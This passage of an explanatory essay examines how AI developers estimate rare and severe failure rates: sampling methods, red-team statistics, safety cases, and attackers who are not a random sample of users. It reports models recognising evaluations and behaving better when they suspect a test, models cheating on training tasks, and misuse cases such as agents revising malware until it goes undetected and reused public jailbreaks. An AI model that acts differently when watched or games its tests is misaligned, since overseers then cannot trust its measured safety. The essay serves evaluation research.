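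The estimate is correct on average only if the unsafe version can produce every harmful answer that the original can. Angell and colleagues guarantee this by mixing some of the original model into the unsafe one. An estimate that is correct on average can still be wrong nearly every time if the average depends on rare answers with huge weights. EleutherAI, a research group, used importance sampling to estimate how often a model in training would cheat on its tasks. Early in training, the estimates were too low by orders of magnitude. Their trend still correctly predicted which kinds of cheating would emerge later, so the method was useful for early warning.

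Several newer papers report large reductions in sampling, though on different problems. *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts* extrapolates along a path between the original model and a modified one. On HarmBench prompts that the small model Qwen 3 4B had refused 100 times in a row, this method predicted which ones would succeed within 100,000 tries as well as ordinary sampling did, with up to 30 times fewer samples. This required only ranking the prompts, which is easier than estimating a rate. Dorman (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, reports a 100-million-fold improvement over direct sampling with a technique from statistical physics, but the experiments measured the readability of children's stories from a small model. *PosteriorBench* (2026) compares ways of training a model to generate realistic examples of a rare behaviour. None of the earlier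 training methods it tested did better than collecting real examples by brute force and training on those.

Angell and colleagues pooled their 7,725 reworded requests to turn risks for single queries into a forecast for deployment. They estimated the risk of a random 30% and used those estimates to predict the worst risk among the rest. The predictions were close, but both parts came from rewordings of the same 309 requests, so this test also doesn't address what users send. The researchers say a valuable next step would be to model ordinary, harmless requests and estimate how often a model fails on them.

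## Recognised tests, persistent attackers and rare severe failures

A developer who tests a model on exactly the mix of requests it receives in deployment can still get the failure rate wrong. The model may recognise the test and behave differently. Even if it doesn't, a sample of ordinary requests includes few from determined attackers and may include none that trigger the worst failures.

### How often a model can spot a test

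According to Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026), when the company calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means the model scored better on evaluations someone built. The comparison holds for users only if the model responds to a test prompt as it would to the same prompt from a user.

Williams and colleagues measured evaluation awareness in GPT-5.2 in three ways. They showed a fresh copy of the model each complete conversation and asked whether it was a test or real use. They also used two monitoring models to check the reasoning GPT-5.2 had written during the conversation, one for explicit statements that this was an alignment test and the other for any reasoning about how the model was being overseen or graded.

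| Conversations | Classified as a test when asked | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Reasoning about oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production traffic | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replayed production conversations | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Scheming tests | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Reward-hacking tests | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| SWE-bench (programming) | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 99.93% | 0% | 1.46% |
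| OpenAI's private question set | 98.89% | 0% | 0.84% |

Scheming tests check whether a model secretly works against its developer's intentions, and reward-hacking tests check whether it cheats to get a good score. GPT-5.2 identified nearly all the test conversations, mostly from obvious cues in the format, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py. Many of the real conversations it mistook for tests came from people trying out the model or asking for help with school assignments. GPT-5.2's results were similar on replayed and real conversations, which is a strong argument for deployment simulation.

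None of the test sets in this comparison consists of jailbreaks or openly harmful requests, so the figures don't directly measure how recognisable a red-team set is. AdvBench's commands are probably easy to recognise as tests. But someone who copies a published jailbreak sends the model the same text as a tester, and a model that refuses because the text looks like red-teaming will refuse that person too. Recognition is a bigger problem in tests that imitate ordinary work, where the model can recognise the test from artificial details that real users' requests lack.

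### Recognising a test and acting on it

GPT-5.2 could identify every reward-hacking test when asked, but its reasoning mentioned an alignment test in only 1.2% of them. A model that can recognise a test may not consider whether it is being tested, or may do so without changing its behaviour. It may also act on a suspicion that never appears in its written reasoning.

Suppose a model fails on 10% of a certain kind of request when it classifies the request as real, and never fails when it classifies the request as a test. If it correctly identifies 99% of test prompts, its measured failure rate is 0.1%. If it also mistakes 5% of real conversations for tests, its failure rate in production is 9.5%, which is 95 times as high, and reweighting can't correct the difference.

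Meta looked for such a difference in Muse Spark, a model it released in April 2026. Apollo Research, an outside testing group, had found the highest rate of evaluation awareness it had seen in any model. Muse Spark often called scenarios alignment tests and sometimes named Apollo as the likely author. For its *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, Meta ran a classifier over the model's reasoning on the company's own selection of alignment evaluations. On average, the model showed at least some suspicion of a test in 10.9% of samples and clearly recognised one in 3.9%. The classifier labelled awareness as having influenced the model's behaviour in 5.0% of samples.

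Muse Spark's rate of suspicion that it was being tested averaged 17.6% on publicly available evaluations and 1.0% on internal ones that nobody had discussed in public. Its training data may have included descriptions of the public tests, or the internal ones may be more realistic.

Meta then compared samples in which the model voiced suspicion with samples in which it didn't. Three evaluations showed a statistically significant difference:

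| Evaluation | Result measured | With suspicion | Without suspicion |
|---|---|---|---|
| AbstentionBench | Correctly declining to answer | 82% | 57% |
| CharXiv Missing Images | Making up an answer about an absent image | 14% | 32% |
| IHEval | Score for obeying the right instructions when they conflict | 0.87 | 0.82 |

In all three, the model did better when it suspected a test. Meta describes this as 3 of 20 evaluations, but in some of the 20 the model showed no awareness of being tested. The report prints a comparison for nine evaluations, and 3 of 9 is less reassuring.

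The effect on the overall scores was still small, because the model seldom voiced suspicion. On AbstentionBench it did so in 8.5% of samples. If suspicion caused the whole difference, it raised the overall score by only about two percentage points. The same difference would change the overall score far more on a test where the model was suspicious most of the time.

Suspicion may not have caused the difference, and Meta warns against reading the comparison that way. In one sample, Muse Spark's reasoning included both that names alone couldn't settle the answer and that the question was a test for stereotyping. An obviously unanswerable question could prompt both the suspicion and the correct response. A better experiment would send the model the same request with and without the details that reveal it is a test. The comparison also can't detect cases where the model acts on suspicion without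 stating it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

### Radiologists in tests and in the clinic

Radiologists also work differently in tests, though researchers disagree about the direction of the difference. For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal workload of a hospital's breast-screening service over nine months. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. Six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a test session, where half the cases had cancer, and missed 12%.

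*The "Laboratory" Effect* (Gur, Bandos and colleagues, 2008) compared how nine radiologists read mammograms in the clinic with how they reread them in a laboratory set with extra cancers. The radiologists performed significantly better in the clinic and differed less from one another there.

The two results may be compatible. If radiologists call more scans suspicious during a test, they will miss fewer cancers but raise more false alarms, and their overall accuracy can fall. They also have less at stake when no patient is waiting for the result. Either way, a radiologist's accuracy on a test set isn't a reliable estimate of their accuracy at work, even on identical images.

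The radiologists in the first study could learn during the session that cancer was common. A language model usually receives each test prompt in a separate conversation, so it can't detect that half the set is harmful and can only recognise the test from the prompt itself. A developer therefore can't fix the problem by adding more harmless prompts to the set, although a realistic proportion of healthy patients might help with radiologists.

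A model that suspects a test may refuse more carefully, which makes the red-team success rate too low. If it instead concludes that the scenario is fictional and nobody can be hurt, it may comply more readily, which makes the rate too high.

### Attackers are not a random sample

In medicine, a case report describes one or a few patients in detail. It can establish that a disease exists and show how it develops, but not how common it is. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) does the same for misuse of Claude. It covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, and warns that these are the most notable and novel cases the company found, not typical misuse.

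One case is an espionage operation that Anthropic links to Midnight Blizzard, a Russian state hacking group. Its targets included more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. The operators used AI agents to check whether security products detected their malware and, if so, to modify it until it went undetected. The attackers were adapting more to their victims' defences than to the model's refusals, but Anthropic says sophisticated actors also continuously test its safeguards.

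In another case, suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and threatening to publish it, stole API keys. These credentials let a customer's software use an AI model, and one attacker used a stolen key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Requests made with a stolen key look like the victim's own. They would also be missing from a study like that of Williams and colleagues, who excluded API traffic from their ChatGPT sample.

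A single group can use a model heavily and still barely appear in a sample of traffic. Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026) describes religious affairs intelligence work in China that used to need many teams of analysts. According to Anthropic's report, one office now produces thousands of investigations a month with an AI assistant. Suppose it runs 5,000 investigations a month, each in one conversation, on a service with three billion conversations a month. A random sample of a million conversations would contain one or two of them.

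A judge might not flag those one or two either. One use of Claude that Axios lists is assessing how politically sensitive social media posts are. A single such request could come from a content moderator or a political scientist, and the harm becomes clear only from who is asking and what happens to the people identified. A production rate that counts bad replies one at a time will miss this harm.

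Counts of banned accounts have a different problem, which is that they include only the attackers who were caught. *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), an article by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, summarizes Anthropic's analysis of 832 accounts banned for malicious cyber activity over a year. About two-thirds of them had used AI for offensive tooling such as malware. If writing malware is easier to detect than researching a victim, the true share among attackers is lower. Nobody can work out from these accounts how many attackers escaped notice.

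Attackers also choose which model to use. Apart from one case of distillation (training another model on Claude's outputs), the misuse in Anthropic's report involved its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models rather than the more capable Fable and Mythos. Anthropic credits the stronger safeguards on Fable and Mythos, at least for cyber operations, and these are probably part of the reason. But Fable was publicly available for only the last few months of the period, and an attacker who has trouble with one model can switch to another. If safeguards only send attackers to other models, the safeguarded model's production rate falls by more than total harm does.

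Attackers also share and reuse methods. *Security Stress Test* (2026), by the research organisation FAR.AI, reports that a public jailbreak for an earlier DeepSeek model still worked unchanged on DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Low-skill attacks succeeded 98% to 100% of the time in every harmful domain tested. The red-team rate should carry over fairly well here, at least to people who copy the same jailbreak and make similar requests, but it doesn't show how many such people there are.

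A red team can underestimate attackers too. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* says that the company may in future have to stop attackers more sophisticated than its current methods can simulate. Those methods include a bug bounty, which pays outsiders for finding jailbreaks. In response, Anthropic built an automated red-teaming system meant to match or exceed the combined findings of the hundreds of bounty participants. In October 2026 it declared that goal met, after comparing the system with bounties run on its biological weapons classifiers between April and September. That comparison is weaker evidence about a state-sponsored team that keeps its discoveries secret than about bounty participants.

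### One success against an average

For the most serious kinds of misuse, average failure rates are arguably irrelevant. If a single person who gets help with a biological weapon could kill thousands, it hardly matters that the model refused the other 99.99% of requests. On this view, a red team should look for any attack that works, and a developer should treat one reproducible success as a reason to withhold the model or strengthen its safeguards.

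An average over all traffic can hide the few requests that matter, and when an attack is easy to copy, the first success may lead to many more. But a single successful attack can't be the whole basis for a decision, because a sufficiently determined search will find some failure in nearly any model. A developer that treated every success as equally alarming couldn't distinguish a jailbreak that takes ten minutes from one that takes a team of experts a year.

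A mathematical version of the worst-case argument has the same gap. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) applies the theory of computation to guardrails, which decide whether a model's output may pass. One of its results is that, under its assumptions, a guardrail must make infinitely many errors. The paper notes that this sets no minimum on the average error rate and doesn't determine how likely or costly a successful attack is. Infinitely many errors can have a tiny total probability. If the first error has a probability of one in two billion and each later error is half as likely as the one before, the total is one in a billion.

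That total assumes a fixed distribution of outputs, but an attacker will look for the errors. The probability of catastrophic misuse therefore depends on who tries, how hard they try and what they can do with the model's answer. Someone who rejects average rates still has to estimate these factors, or decide without knowing whether the risk is large or small.

### From red-team hours to expected harm

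A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) sets out one for a hypothetical AI assistant. The case is meant to show that, with safeguards in place, the expected large-scale harm from the assistant stays below a chosen threshold.

Experts on misuse first write a representative set of harmful requests. Members of a red team then try to get the model to fulfil them, and the developer plots the number of requests each member gets fulfilled against the hours spent. The developer adjusts these curves for safeguards tested separately, such as account bans, and extrapolates them into a smooth trend. The result measures how much work the safeguards impose on an attacker, which is more useful here than a single success rate.

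To get from effort to harm, one also needs to know how many people would make that effort and what they could do with the help. Here is an invented example for one year:

| Time each person would spend | People | Chance of getting help | People helped | Chance that help leads to an attack | Expected attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 9,000 | 0.1% | 9 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.0009 |
| 10 hours | 990 | 2% | 20 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.02 |
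| 1,000 hours | 10 | 80% | 8 | 1 in 20 | 0.4 |

The ten most persistent people account for about 95% of the expected attacks. Blocking every one-hour user would cut the number of people who get help by a quarter, but would cut expected attacks by only 0.2%. Halving the ten most persistent people's chance of getting help would cut expected attacks from 0.42 to 0.22. A developer who judged its safeguards by the share of all attempts that succeed could easily focus on less persistent users instead.

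A red team can supply evidence for only the third column. Estimates for the other columns have to come from criminology, intelligence work and knowledge of how hard the attacks are to carry out. If there were 30 persistent people instead of 10, expected attacks would roughly triple even if the model stayed the same. Some of those people might succeed without AI, and a fair estimate of the harm the model adds would exclude them.

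Even the 80% at the bottom of the third column is uncertain. Few red-teamers spend 1,000 hours on one model, so that figure would have to come from extending the trend. A smooth trend also describes universal jailbreaks poorly. An attacker may get nothing for weeks, then find one technique that works on everything and have every request answered within an hour.

These are reasons to show a wide range of estimates, but the calculation is still useful. If a developer publishes it, others can see which number the conclusion depends on and dispute that number, which they can't do when given only an attack success rate of 5%.

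### Failures too rare to sample

If a failure occurs independently in each conversation with probability $p$, the chance of seeing none in $n$ conversations is

$$(1-p)^n \approx e^{-np}$$

The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which this chance falls to 5%. Setting $e^{-np} = 0.05$ gives $np = 2.996$, so the bound is about $3/n$, which statisticians call the rule of three. For a model that fails on none of AdvBench's 520 prompts, the bound is about 0.57%.

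If a model has a catastrophic failure once in ten million conversations, a simulation of one million conversations probably wouldn't contain it. Williams and colleagues use this example to show a limit of their own method.

| Conversations, with no failures seen | 95% upper bound | Chance that a one-in-ten-million failure would have appeared |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 30 per million | 1% |
| 1 million | 3 per million | 10% |
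| 10 million | 0.3 per million | 63% |
| 30 million | 0.1 per million | 95% |

A million clean conversations are compatible with a failure rate 30 times as high as the one in question. Someone who initially saw a 50% chance that the model had this flaw and a 50% chance that it had no flaw at all would still put the chance of the flaw at about 48% after seeing them.

On a service with 100 million conversations a day, one failure per ten million conversations means ten failures a day. The bound of 3 per million allows up to 300 a day. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much harm each failure does. If one severe failure does as much harm as a million minor ones, severe failures at a rate of 3 per million do as much expected harm as three minor failures in every conversation.

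The bound is optimistic in practice. It assumes that the judge detects every failure, and if the judge detects only half, the bound doubles to 6 per million. It also assumes that conversations are independent. If a failure depends mainly on who the user is, and the million conversations came from 50,000 people, the sample is closer to 50,000 observations and can rule out only a rate above about 6 per 100,000 users.

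A sample of ordinary chats gives no bound on what happens when a skilled group works on an attack for months, because such groups hardly ever appear in the sample.

Red-teaming is useful for finding severe failures because testers can look for them directly. A tester who suspects that a model will help with a certain weapon can ask about that weapon a thousand times, while a million randomly sampled conversations may never mention it. If the model never fails, the tester has ruled out frequent failure only on the kinds of requests tested, and has to argue separately that these include the dangerous ones.

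Statistical methods for tail risks can get more information from a sample of a given size by oversampling likely failures and then correcting for the oversampling. But Williams and colleagues note that even these methods may not help with failures that depend on a model's new abilities. If a new model can send money or operate laboratory equipment, conversations with a predecessor that could do neither may contain no request that would trigger such a failure, however many the developer replays.
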